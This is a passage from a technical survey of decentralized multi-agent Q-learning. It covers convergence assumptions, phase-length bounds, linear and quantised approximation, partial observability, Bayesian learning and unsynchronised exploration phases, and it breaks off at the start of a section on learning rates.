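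*A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) makes the same point for a single agent. In its example, every state has one action and every reward is 1. If the agent cannot return to some state, a wrong initial estimate for that state can persist forever, whatever learning rates the agent uses.

A designer can often avoid the problem by sending the agents back to a random state whenever the game ends. The learning rule then has to treat the value after the end as 0, or the restart would change the Q-values.

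### What aperiodicity adds

Visiting every state-action pair again and again is enough for eventual convergence. Bounds on convergence time usually also require the influence of the starting state to fade. It never fades in a periodic process, such as a game that alternates between day and night whatever the agents do, because the first state and the number of steps always determine whether it is day or night.

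A finite process is ergodic if it can get from every state to every other and is not periodic. The probability of finding it in each state then approaches a long-run value that does not depend on where it started. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which, from any starting pair, the probability of any event is within 1/4 of its long-run value. For the game of day and night, t_mix is infinite.

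Gao and colleagues list aperiodicity as a separate assumption, but their version of reachability already implies it because it requires the same H for all pairs of states. The agents can return from any state to itself in exactly H steps, or in exactly H + 1 by taking one step anywhere and then H more. The period must divide both numbers, so it is 1. Arslan and Yüksel let H differ between pairs of states, so unlike the finite-sample theorem, theirs covers the game of day and night.

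An infinite mixing time doesn't mean that learning is slow. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Peng, 2026) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the agent chooses at random and the state stays the same with probability α. As α falls to 0, the mixing time grows like 1/α. But the average wait for any state-action pair never exceeds four steps, even at α = 0, when the states alternate. Nanda and Chen handle periodicity by analysing a "lazy" version of the process, which stays where it is half the time. They use this version only in their proof, and the agent learns from the original process.

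### What bounded rewards contribute

If no reward is larger than r_max in size, no Q-value can be larger than r_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_max/(1 − γ). With r_max = 10 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 100. The Q-learning update keeps estimates within the same limit. If B = r_max/(1 − γ) is the largest estimate in the table, an update can produce at most

(1 − α)B + α(r_max + γB) = B.

This gives the agents the bounded range of tables that the proof requires.

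In a finite game with a fixed reward for each state and joint action, rewards are bounded because there are only finitely many of them. They still look random to an independent learner, since they depend on other players' actions, which it can't see.

The asymptotic proof, like Tsitsiklis's theorem, needs only finite variance, so it would still hold with normally distributed measurement noise. But bounded rewards give much stronger control over sampling error. Suppose an agent wants to estimate an average reward to within 0.1, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this after 496 samples. If the agent knows only that their variance is at most 1/4, Chebyshev's inequality requires 250,000. This difference matters because the proof works only if very few phases are bad.

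Heavy-tailed rewards produce extreme values so often that their variance is infinite. Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give transmission times in wireless networks and the running times of search algorithms as examples of heavy tails. They simulated temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy, in a process with 64 states. The probability that the noise exceeded x fell like x^−1.4, so the noise had a finite mean but infinite variance. In a noticeable share of runs, the error did not shrink, or even grew, despite a small learning rate and averaging of the estimates.

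Their learner approximated values with four features, but learners that use tables have the same weakness. With learning rates of 1/nʳ, the n-th reward shifts an estimate by more than 1 if the noise exceeds about nʳ, which happens with a probability of about n^(−1.4r). For r = 0.51, the value in Arslan and Yüksel's simulation, these probabilities add up to infinity, so such jumps never stop. For r = 1, the sum is finite, so the jumps eventually stop. In a game with a single state and no future rewards, the estimate is then an ordinary average, which converges, but so slowly that an agent needs around ten billion samples before the chance of an error above 1 falls to 1 in 10,000.

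Learning is therefore still possible with heavy-tailed rewards, although the standard proof and some learning rates no longer work. Cayci and Eryilmaz skip any update that exceeds a limit, which they raise over time, and prove that the error goes to zero if the features can represent the true values. The Q-learning variant in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) replaces very large rewards with 0. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (2025) uses an estimate of the expected reward in each update instead of the latest reward.

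### How long a phase must be

Arslan and Yüksel prove that some phase length is sufficient but don't calculate it. Gao and colleagues do, using a bound from *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020). The bound is for a single agent that follows a fixed policy and updates one entry of its table per step, which describes each agent's situation during a phase. In the notation used here, a phase is long enough if

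T ≥ (c/μ_min) · [ 1/((1 − γ)⁵θ²) + t_mix/(1 − γ) ] · log(NL|S|AT/ε) · log(1/((1 − γ)²θ)).

Here c is a constant, |S| is the number of states, L is the number of phases in a block, and ε is the allowed probability that a block contains a bad phase. Gao and colleagues allow rewards up to any r_max, but the formula doesn't include r_max, so it is safest to rescale all rewards to between 0 and 1 before using it.

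The factor 1/μ_min accounts for rare state-action pairs, where μ_min is the lowest long-run frequency with which any agent visits any pair. If an agent meets a pair once in 1,000 steps, it needs 100,000 steps to collect 100 samples. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the corresponding bound for a learner that can sample every pair equally often has the number of state-action pairs in place of 1/μ_min.

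θ is the largest error that learning may leave in any Q-value. The theorem sets it to ζ̄/16, half of the ζ̄/8 that the test for best replies can tolerate, and reserves the other half for the distortion from experiments. Because θ is squared, a value gap half as large requires about four times as many samples.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. Each estimate depends on estimates for later states, so errors add up over this horizon. The factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ is 100,000 at γ = 0.9 and ten billion at γ = 0.99.

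The mixing time matters only at the start, as part of a fixed waiting period that doesn't depend on the target accuracy. The first term in the square brackets is therefore larger when θ is very small.

The first logarithm ensures that the bound holds at once for all agents, all entries of their tables and all phases in a block. T appears on both sides of the condition, but the logarithm grows so slowly that some T always satisfies it. Making bad blocks ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the logarithm, so improving reliability lengthens the phase much less than improving accuracy does.

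The theorem also replaces the shrinking learning rates of the original algorithm with a constant one, which depends on θ and the mixing time.

If all phases are this long, the joint policy is an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ at every update after the first K phases. When p̂ and δ are small, K is roughly L/(p̂²δ). For the earlier example of two agents with four policies each, where p̂ = 1/256 and L = 2, a probability of 95 per cent requires about 2.3 million phases.

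Most of these phases are unnecessary. If at most one block in 10,000 contains a bad phase, the recursion from the previous section reaches 95 per cent after about 1,830 phases. Each phase needs to be only slightly longer, because its length depends on the logarithm of ε.

### Why the bound grows so quickly

An independent learner can't calculate μ_min or t_mix, because both depend on the whole game and on everyone's policies. Gao and colleagues therefore bound them for all possible baseline policies at once:

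1/μ_min ≤ (1/κ)(A/ρ)ᴺᴴ⁺¹,

t_mix ≤ (H + 1) [ (log 4)(1/κ)(A/ρ)ᴺᴴ + 1 ].

Suppose two agents have three actions each, ρ = 0.4, and two well-chosen joint actions always take the game from any state to any other, so H = 2 and κ = 1. Each agent takes any given action with probability at least 0.4/3 = 1/7.5, so the agents take both required joint actions in a row with probability at least 1/7.5⁴, or about 1 in 3,164. One agent then takes a given action in the new state with probability at least 1/7.5, so the rarest state-action pair comes up at least once in 7.5⁵ steps on average, or about 23,700. The mixing time is at most 3 × (1.386 × 3,164 + 1), or about 13,200 steps.

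With H = 2, each additional agent multiplies both bounds by about 56:

| Number of agents | Most steps between visits to the rarest pair, on average | Bound on the mixing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,700 | 13,200 |
| 3 | 1.3 million | 740,000 |
| 4 | 75 million | 42 million |
| 5 | 4.2 billion | 2.3 billion |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Some games do become this hard. Suppose the agents can enter a state only if all of them press a button at the same time, and none of their baseline policies presses it. With ten agents, three actions and ρ = 0.4, this happens about once in 563 million steps. Until it does, no agent has any data about the state, and changing the learning rate can't help. Peng constructs a two-state problem in which a learner whose estimates start at 0 still has the largest possible error after T steps with probability at least e^(−8T/h), where h is the longest average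 wait for a pair. This holds for any learning rates between 0 and 1, even if the learner adapts them as it goes.

In other games, a single agent can reach every state by itself. The exponential growth there comes only from the bound, which assumes that every agent must act in a particular way.

A higher ρ makes rare pairs more common, but it also distorts the estimates more. The theorem limits the distortion first and accepts the phase length that results. For two agents it sets

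ρ = ζ̄(1 − γ)/(16C),

where C is the constant from the earlier bound on this distortion. With γ = 0.75, ζ̄ = 0.5 and C = 1, ρ is only about 0.008. The constant c and the logarithms aside, the explicit bounds then give a phase of about 3 × 10²⁴ steps. At ρ = 0.4 they would give 26 billion, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that the agents could still recognise their best replies.

The phase length is so sensitive to ρ because the waiting period contains the product of 1/μ_min and t_mix. With two agents and H = 2, halving ρ multiplies this product by about 2⁹ = 512. The permitted ρ also falls as agents are added, so the phase length grows even faster with the number of agents than it does in the table.

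Nanda and Chen find a related trade-off for a single agent whose policy changes as it learns. When the agent takes more random actions, its estimates improve faster, but its behaviour stays further from the optimal policy.

### Sharper single-agent bounds

Gao and colleagues' argument works with any single-agent bound that applies to a fixed policy, so better bounds also shorten the phases. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) replaced the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ) with the fourth, which makes the first term 10 times smaller at γ = 0.9. The fourth power is the best possible for ordinary Q-learning. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a matching lower bound and concludes that any further reduction requires a more sophisticated algorithm.

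Peng's bound from October 2026 keeps the fourth power but has a much shorter waiting period. Up to logarithms and constants, it is

T ≥ 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁴θ²) + h.

The mixing time no longer appears, so the bound also covers periodic games. The waiting period h is now added to the first term without being multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) or divided by μ_min.

Peng's theorem is about one agent, but every exploration phase satisfies its conditions if the agents reset their tables to 0 and rescale their rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem also allows the reward and the next state to be correlated, as they usually are when both depend on the other agents' unseen actions.

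In the example with ρ = 0.4, agents get from any state-action pair to any other within three steps with probability at least 1/23,700, so the average wait is at most about 71,000 steps. Peng measures waits in the process run backwards in time, which at most doubles this limit, so h is still tiny compared with the first term. Substituting Peng's bound into Gao and colleagues' argument reduces the phase length from 26 billion steps to about 6 billion at ρ = 0.4, and from 3 × 10²⁴ to about 2 × 10¹⁸ at ρ = 0.008. These phases are still impractically long because the agents must visit the rarest pair many times in each one.

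Peng also shows how an agent can choose its learning rate without knowing μ_min, the mixing time or the accuracy it needs. The agent spends the first half of its steps counting its visits to each pair. It then calculates a constant learning rate from the smallest count and learns from 0 during the second half. An independent learner could do this in every phase, but it would still not know how long the phase should be, because that depends on the value gap.

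### The grid experiment

Gao and colleagues tested the algorithm on a three-by-three grid. One agent controls vertical movement and the other horizontal. Each can move one cell in either direction or stay, but cannot leave the grid. Both earn −1 at every step until they reach the top left corner, where the game stays forever and every action earns 0. Each agent has two possible actions in six cells and three in the other three, which gives 2⁶ × 3³ = 1,728 policies per agent and almost three million joint policies.

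The quickest route to the corner takes one or two steps, depending on the starting cell, and is worth −1 or −1.75 with the discount factor of 0.75. There are also much worse equilibria. If both agents always move away from the corner, neither has a reason to change, because neither can get the game there alone. They then earn −1 per step forever, which is worth −4. The experiment measured how often the agents were at any equilibrium, good or bad.

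The agents used ρ = 0.4, λ = 0.3 and learning rates of 1/√n. In one set of tests, Gao and colleagues kept phases at 200 steps and varied the number of phases from 10 to 1,000. In the other, they kept the number of phases at 200 and varied their length from 10 to 2,000 steps. They ran each setting 50 times from random joint policies. The agents spent a larger share of updates at equilibrium when they had more phases and when phases were longer.

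With at least 20 phases of 200 steps, every run reached an equilibrium at least once. This doesn't show that the agents stayed there, although Gao and colleagues interpret it as convergence in every run.

These phases are millions of times shorter than the 6 billion steps calculated above. The grid helps explain why. If the corner were an ordinary cell, the agents could get from any cell to any other in two steps, so the grid would have the same N, A, H and κ as the worked example. If both baseline policies also steered towards the opposite corner, the rarest pair would come up once in 4,205 steps, compared with the bound of 23,700, and the mixing time would be three steps, compared with 13,200. Agents can also choose the right action long before all their Q-values are as accurate as the proof requires.

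However, the grid violates the theorem's reachability assumption, because no joint action leads out of the corner. Even if both baseline policies steer away from the corner, random actions bring the agents there after about 900 steps on average, which is less than five 200-step phases. After that, they would learn nothing more about the other eight cells.

Gao and colleagues don't say whether they restarted the game after it reached the corner, and we can't tell from the results. Without restarts, the estimates for the other cells would stop changing, and the policies there would soon settle. A run that happened to settle at an equilibrium would count as a success at every later update, even though its agents had stopped learning. The experiment therefore shows that short phases can be enough to find an equilibrium, but it doesn't test the theorem under the theorem's own assumptions.

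## What happens when agents cannot represent their Q-functions exactly?

So far, every agent has stored a separate estimate for each action in each state. A robot with ten sensors that each give one of ten readings has ten billion possible states, too many to visit each one even once. A state that includes a continuous quantity, such as temperature, has infinitely many values. Agents in such games need to estimate Q-values with a formula that has fewer adjustable numbers than there are state-action pairs, and the formula may not be able to represent their true Q-functions exactly.

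### Realizability

A Q-function is realizable if it belongs to the set of functions that the agent can represent. A table with one entry per state-action pair can represent any function, so realizability holds trivially. A linear learner instead uses a fixed list of d features, which are numbers computed from the state and action, and learns one weight for each:

Q̂(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

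An agent in a game has a different Q-function for every joint policy the other agents may hold during a phase, and its features must fit all of them, whereas a single agent in a fixed environment has only one Q-function to represent.

For example, suppose two agents each choose between two actions, and both earn 1 if their actions match and −1 if they don't. There are two states, and each is equally likely to come next, whatever the agents do. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ = 0. Each agent has a single feature, which is 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2 in both states. The table gives an agent's true Q-values against each of its partner's policies, and the weight θ that minimizes the sum of squared errors in fitting them. As before, (1, 2) means action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2.

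| Partner's policy | Q-values of actions 1 and 2 in state 1 | Q-values of actions 1 and 2 in state 2 | Best θ | Best replies according to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (2, 2) | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1 | (2, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0 | all four policies |
| (2, 1) | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | all four policies |

The feature fits perfectly when the partner takes the same action in both states. When the partner's action depends on the state, the best fit is 0 everywhere, so the agent values good and bad replies equally. A designer who tested the feature only against the first two policies would miss the problem. Two features, one for each state, would represent all four Q-functions.

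### Q-learning with features

Gao and colleagues give a linear version of decentralized Q-learning. The exploration phases and the rule for revising policies stay the same, but the agent now updates its weights after each reward:

θ ← θ + α φ(s, a) [ r + γ max_b Q̂(s′, b) − Q̂(s, a) ].

One sample therefore changes the estimates for many state-action pairs. In the two-state game with θ = 0 and α = 0.1, an agent that earns 1 from action 1 in state 1 raises θ to 0.1. This also raises its estimate for action 1 in state 2, where that action may earn −1.

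Since agents may misjudge their best replies, Gao and colleagues define a new target, the linear approximated equilibrium. In every state, each agent's policy picks an action that maximizes the least-squares approximation to its true Q-function against the others' policies.

Six of the 16 joint policies in the two-state game meet this definition. Four are the true equilibria, in which both agents have the same policy. In the other two, one agent plays (1, 2) and the other plays (2, 1). The agents mismatch at every step and earn the lowest possible reward, but with θ = 0 neither has any sign that another policy would be better.

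A true equilibrium may also not be a linear approximated equilibrium. Suppose the stakes in state 1 are 3 and −3, and the feature takes the same two values there. The best fit against a partner who plays (1, 2) is θ = 0.8, which gives action 1 the higher estimated value in both states. It is a true equilibrium for both agents to play (1, 2), but their estimated values would lead each of them to switch to (1, 1).

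Gao and colleagues prove that after enough phases, each sufficiently long, the agents are at a linear approximated equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ at every later update. The game must be weakly acyclic when its best-reply graph is built from the fitted values, and this graph may differ from the true one. The features must also be linearly independent, which designers can always ensure by dropping redundant ones. Two further conditions are more restrictive.

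One of them keeps the weights from growing without limit, which they can do even if the true Q-function is realizable. Take an agent with one state, two actions and rewards that are always 0. Its feature is 0.5 for its baseline action and 1 for the other, with γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1. The weight θ = 0 gives the true Q-function. But if θ starts above 0, the highest estimate for the next step is θ. Each time the agent takes its baseline action, it compares 0.9θ with its current estimate of 0.5θ and raises θ. Taking the other action lowers θ slightly, but the agent does this in only 5 per cent of steps, so θ keeps growing.

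To exclude such cases, Gao and colleagues adopt a condition from single-agent theory. It requires that, for any weights θ, the average of Q̂(s, a)² over the pairs the agent visits exceed γ² times the average of max_b Q̂(s, b)² by a margin proportional to the squared length of θ. The inequality in their paper appears to lack a minus sign in front of this margin. As printed, the inequality would hold for every set of normalised features, including the one that causes divergence here.

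The other condition limits the Bellman error, which is the distance between a fitted function and the result of applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to it. For every joint policy of the other agents, some choice of weights must keep this error below (1 − γ)/8 times the smallest non-zero difference between two actions' fitted values. In the original two-state game, the limit is 0.25, but the error against a partner who plays (1, 2) is 2, so the theorem doesn't apply.

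It does apply if state 2 hardly matters. Suppose the rewards there are only 0.1 and −0.1 and the feature is 0, so the error is about 0.14. The agents learn to match in state 1, but the two actions in state 2 look equally good to them, so they may mismatch there forever.

The definition's least-squares fit also differs from the algorithm's. It counts every state-action pair equally, while the algorithm gives more weight to pairs the learner visits often. If state 1 came up 60 per cent of the time in the original game, the learned weight against (1, 2) would be 0.2 instead of 0, and action 1 would look better in both states. The proof treats the two fits as the same, but only realizability ensures that they are.

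If an agent's Q-function is realizable against every joint policy of the others, including their random actions, both problems disappear. The linear approximated equilibria are then exactly the true equilibria, and Gao and colleagues prove that the agents reach one with high probability. However, the phases may have to be much longer than tables would need for the same reliability. Making bad phases ten times rarer requires phases roughly ten times as long, whereas the bound for tables grows only logarithmically.

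Gao and colleagues repeated their grid experiment with 18 features, each a product of powers of the two coordinates and the action. With at least 100 phases of 1,000 steps, every run visited a linear approximated equilibrium at least once. When the agents used tables, 20 phases of 200 steps had been enough to visit a true equilibrium. The grid has only 21 state-action pairs per agent, so 18 features save little over a table. Gao and colleagues didn't count how many of the linear approximated equilibria were true ones.

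### Continuous states

Another way to handle a large state space, called quantised Q-learning, is to divide it into bins and keep a table with one entry for each bin and action. This is equivalent to a linear learner whose features each equal 1 for one bin and action and 0 elsewhere. Each update therefore changes only one entry, and the estimates can't diverge as they did in the example above.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (Altabaa, Yongacoglu and Yüksel, 2023) combines this method with exploration phases. Each agent may use its own bins. During a long phase, an agent's table approaches the Q-function of a simplified decision process with one state per bin. Each bin's rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the states inside it, weighted by how often each state occurs.

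Altabaa and colleagues prove that if the bins are fine enough and the phases long enough, policies based on these tables are nearly optimal against the policies that the other agents followed during the phase, including their random actions. The proof requires bounded rewards, and both rewards and transition probabilities must change continuously with the state. Without continuity, two neighbouring states could require opposite actions however fine the bins were. The proof also requires that, under every joint policy, the state settles into a single long-run distribution and every agent keeps visiting each of its bins and trying every action there.

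Near-optimal updates do not guarantee that agents reach an equilibrium, as the cycle in Shapley's game shows. Altabaa and colleagues show that, in general, if the agents stop changing their policies, they are at an ε-equilibrium, and ε shrinks as the bins get finer. For the agents to stop, the game must be weakly acyclic when best replies follow the binned Q-functions. This holds, for example, if the game is weakly acyclic under the true Q-functions, every best reply is unique and the bins are fine enough. Games with continuous states may not even have an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state, and Altabaa and colleagues cite examples by Levy.

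Finer bins can also make the estimates harder to use. If the best action changes as the temperature rises, the old and new best actions are equally good at some temperature. A narrower bin can lie closer to that temperature, so the gap between the two actions' values in that bin may be smaller. The tolerance then has to be smaller and the exploration phases longer.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the algorithm, with inertia added, in a team of two agents whose reward is a number x between 0 and 1. If their actions match, x rises by 0.1, and otherwise it falls by 0.1, apart from occasional noise. Each agent rounds x to the nearest multiple of 0.25. This is an easy test for quantisation because the best reply is to copy the partner whatever the value of x, so agents could find it even with very coarse bins.

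However, the odds of the next bin depend on more than the current bin, because rounding hides where a value lies within its bin. The values 0.40 and 0.60 both round to 0.5. After one match, 0.60 becomes 0.70, which rounds to 0.75, whereas 0.40 becomes 0.50 and stays in the same bin. An agent that remembered earlier bins could therefore predict the next one better. Agents that can't observe the whole state face the same difficulty even without rounding.

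### When agents see only part of the state

An agent that sees only part of the state can keep a table with an entry for each observation-action pair, but its true best reply may depend on past observations, which the table leaves out.

Even a single agent can go wrong in this way. Suppose an agent runs a machine that is either cool or hot. Pushing the machine hard earns 10 if it is cool and 0 if it is hot, and makes it hot for the next step. Resting it always earns 4 and cools it. The agent can't tell whether the machine is cool or hot, so its table has only two entries, one for each action.

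Suppose the agent's baseline action is to push, with ρ = 0.1. The machine is hot at 95 per cent of steps, so pushing earns 0.5 on average and resting looks better. If the agent switches to resting, the machine is hot at only 5 per cent of steps. Pushing then earns 9.5 on average, so it looks better again. The agent never settles on one action, however long the phases are, even though no other agent is present. An agent that remembered its last action could alternate between pushing and resting and earn 7 per step on average.

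Unlike in a fully observed game, the agent's own policy affects its Q-estimates here, because it determines how often each hidden state occurs.

*Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) studies this problem in games with many similar agents. Each agent has a local state, and its rewards and transitions depend on this state, its action and the mean field, which is the share of agents in each local state. The paper compares four cases, in which an agent observes (1) everyone's local state, (2) its own state and the mean field, (3) its own state and a summary of the mean field, or (4) only its own state. With 20 agents and three local states, there are about 3.5 billion joint states, but only 630 combinations of an agent's own state and the mean field. If the agent observes its own state and only whether the share in one given state is low or high, six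 combinations remain.

Observing the mean field is enough if all the other agents follow the same policy, because then it doesn't matter which agent is in which state. But independent learners usually have different policies. Suppose one partner always stays where it is and another always heads for state 2. An agent in state 0 sees one partner in state 1 and one in state 2. At the next step, both partners will be in state 2 if the one in state 1 is the one that moves, and otherwise nothing will change. Seeing the same observation twice in a row would show that the partner in state 1 is the one that stays, but a policy based only on the current observation cannot use the earlier one.

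Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that Q-estimates still converge under all four levels of information if all agents keep their policies fixed and give every action a positive probability, and if the state process is ergodic. The limit is the Q-function of an artificial decision process that averages over the hidden states according to their long-run frequencies, so the agent learns as if it faced that process.

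This leads to the idea of a subjective equilibrium. Each agent estimates both the value V of its current policy and the Q-values W of its actions, treating its observation y as if it were the full state. The agents are at a subjective ε-equilibrium if

V(y) ≥ max_a W(y, a) − ε

for every agent and every observation y. Each agent can check its own condition approximately from its own data, and no agent that trusts its estimates has a reason to switch.

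Such an agent may still do badly. In the machine example, pushing with probability 0.6 makes both actions earn 4 on average, so the agent's policy appears optimal to it. But the agent would earn 4.9 by pushing with probability 0.3, and 7 by alternating.

If the agents observe the full state, subjective and true equilibria essentially coincide. If they observe the mean field, a subjective ε-equilibrium exists for every ε > 0, but it may not be a true one. Yongacoglu and colleagues leave open whether one exists when agents observe less. Their algorithm uses exploration phases. Satisfied agents keep their policies, and dissatisfied ones sometimes pick a random policy from a finite list. If agents observe the mean field and the phases are long enough, the agents' policies form a subjective ε-equilibrium with high probability at every sufficiently late update.

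They tested it with 20 agents in a simulated epidemic. Each agent is in bad, medium or good condition and can go about its usual activities, wait or seek care. It observes its own condition and whether at least 35 per cent of agents are in bad condition. With phases of 25,000 steps, all 20 agents were satisfied in 58 per cent of 250 runs after five policy updates and in 84 per cent after 19.

However, the agents accepted any policy whose estimated value was within 6.5 of the best, a wide tolerance given that no agent could earn more than 25 in total. Few agents adopted the policy that the paper describes as sensible, but the paper's formula for this policy contradicts its text. The text recommends that agents in bad condition seek care, whereas under the formula they wait, which would keep them ill forever.

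### Remembering recent observations

Agents can recover some of the missing information by basing their actions on their last m observations and the actions in between. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* that independent learners can then reach a true approximate equilibrium in some games. In these games, each agent has a hidden state that only its own actions influence, so the agents affect each other only through their rewards. The rewards must have a potential at every step, and each game lasts a fixed number of steps.

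A short memory is enough only if old information soon stops mattering. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume filter stability. Suppose an agent could have two different beliefs about its hidden state, based on two different histories. If it now takes the same action and receives the same observation in both cases, the distance between the beliefs must shrink to at most 1 − f times what it was. For rewards between 0 and 1, cutting the memory to m observations then changes the value of a policy by at most

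4 × (number of steps)² × (1 − f)^(m − 1).

In a game of ten steps with f = 0.9, a window of five observations limits this error to 0.04. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 512 such windows, compared with 524,288 complete ten-step histories. If f is 0.5, the bound doesn't fall below 0.1 until the window reaches 13 observations, which is longer than the game.

The agents keep their policies fixed for T games, estimate the rewards and transitions for each window, and then all shift their policies slightly towards the actions they estimate to be best. The required number of games doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents, but it is still very large. For two agents in the ten-step example, with a window of five and a target of ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 7 × 10²⁵ games between policy updates, even if the unknown constants equal 1 and the other quantities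 are as favourable as possible. Jordan and Kamgarpour observed convergence without so many games in simulations of a shared radio channel and a cooperative grid.

The theorem also requires that every observation have some minimum probability in every hidden state, and that the agents' policies visit often enough the windows that matter for their best replies. It guarantees that at least one joint policy during learning is an approximate equilibrium, but not that the last one is.

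### Realizability of beliefs

For Bayesian agents, realizability is about predicting what others will do. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using. It updates these probabilities as it observes their actions, and plays a best reply to its current beliefs. Realizability means that the prior gives positive probability to the others' true strategies. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a "grain of truth". A strategy specifies what an agent does after every possible history, so it includes how the agent learns.

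*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies agents who play a matrix game repeatedly, know their own payoffs and observe all actions. If every agent's prior contains a grain of truth and every agent plays a best reply to its beliefs, then for any ε > 0, play almost surely ends up close to that of an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game. This is because the agents' predictions of future play become accurate, and best replies to accurate predictions are close to an equilibrium. The paper's condition is slightly weaker than a grain of truth, since each agent's beliefs only need to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true strategies.

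Nachbar objected that the agents' priors can rarely all meet such a condition if they are also reasonably open-minded. In matching pennies, suppose each agent's prior covers a long list of deterministic strategies and each agent's best reply is also deterministic. If the second agent's strategy is on the first agent's list, the first eventually predicts every move and wins every round. If the first agent's strategy is on the second's list, the second eventually wins every round. Both can't happen, so at least one agent uses a strategy that the other considers impossible. Nachbar extended this kind of argument to many games and broad sets of strategies, including in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005).

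Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein replied in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) with a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about which of those strategies other players use. A prior over the set can therefore contain a grain of truth. The strategies are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what such programs will do. When a definite answer would make itself false, as in matching pennies, the oracle may answer at random.

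This alone doesn't make the agents converge, because a Bayesian agent may never try the actions that would correct its beliefs. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs, acts optimally for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. These agents converge to ε-equilibria even in unknown environments. No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, although programs can approximate one ever more closely.

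An independent learner with exploration phases does not need such a prior, because it only has to represent its Q-function against the others' current policies. A Bayesian agent would also have to predict how the others revise their policies.

### Deep networks

The convergence theorems above don't cover deep neural networks, which most current reinforcement learning uses. The linear proof assumes fixed features, but deep networks learn their own. The proof for bins relies on updates that change one entry at a time, while every update of a network can change all of its estimates.

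The evidence for independent learners with deep networks is therefore experimental. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu and colleagues (2017) trained two independent deep Q-learners to play the video game Pong with each other. The agents learned to compete when a point for one counted against the other, and to keep the ball in play when losing it counted against both.

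Deep Q-learners usually store past samples and reuse them many times. Like the cards in Watkins and Dayan's proof, many of these samples describe partners who have since changed. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster and colleagues (2017) improved performance in simulated StarCraft battles by adding to the network's input how far training had progressed when each sample was collected. With exploration phases, agents could instead empty the store at the end of each phase, which would be simpler but would leave them far fewer samples to learn from.

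Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) found that independent learners matched or beat methods with joint training on many StarCraft tasks. These learners adjusted their policies directly instead of deriving them from Q-values.

These experiments measure scores, and a high score doesn't show that the agents are at an equilibrium. To check, a researcher could freeze all agents except one and train that one again. If its score improved, the agents were not at an equilibrium. A lack of improvement would be inconclusive, because the network or the training might have failed to find a better reply.

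## Must all agents change their policies at the same time?

In decentralized Q-learning, all agents must start and end each exploration phase at the same steps, even though an independent learner need not know that other agents exist. Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, argued that common phases partly destroy the distributed nature of the method, because the agents have to synchronise. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made a similar objection in the supplement to *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, noting that the agents must coordinate their exploration and keep their policies unchanged within each phase. In 2025, Chasparis wrote more mildly that common phases may not always be desirable. These researchers were all contrasting the method with their own learning rules, which have no phases.

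How much the objection matters depends on who sets up the agents. A designer who installs every robot in a warehouse can give them all the same phase length and starting time, but rival firms' pricing programs have no common designer to do this. Yongacoglu and colleagues also mention systems whose agents exchange their settings over noisy channels and may end up with different values.

### Where the proof relies on common phases

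Arslan and Yüksel let each agent choose its own experimentation rate, inertia and tolerance, but all agents share one list of phase lengths. Their proof depends on this list in two ways. First, they apply the single-agent convergence theorem from the start of a phase to its end, so no agent may change policy during a phase. Second, they call a phase good only if all agents have accurate estimates at the same moment. The agents then all respond to the same joint policy, as in Young's process. If the phases had different boundaries, one agent's tenth phase might overlap with another's sixth and seventh, and the two agents would not be responding to the same joint policy.

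Suppose two agents in Claus and Boutilier's matching game both play action 1, and the first agent is in a phase of 1,000 steps. After 800 steps, its partner's phase ends, and the partner switches to action 2 because of a wrong estimate. If we ignore the partner's random actions, action 1 is now worth 0 to the first agent and action 2 is worth 10. But with learning rates of 1/n, the first agent's estimates at the end of its phase are about 8 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. It therefore keeps action 1, and the agents remain mismatched.

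### The unsynchronised algorithm

Yongacoglu and colleagues make three changes to decentralized Q-learning:

- Each agent chooses its own phase lengths. They can vary from phase to phase, but they must all lie between T and RT steps, where T and R are the same for all agents.
- Each agent uses a constant learning rate α instead of one that shrinks during the phase.
- Agents carry their estimates over to the next phase without resetting them.

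The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

The lower limit T gives every agent time to learn. The upper limit RT prevents some agents from revising their policies a huge number of times during a single phase of another agent.

### Constant and decreasing learning rates

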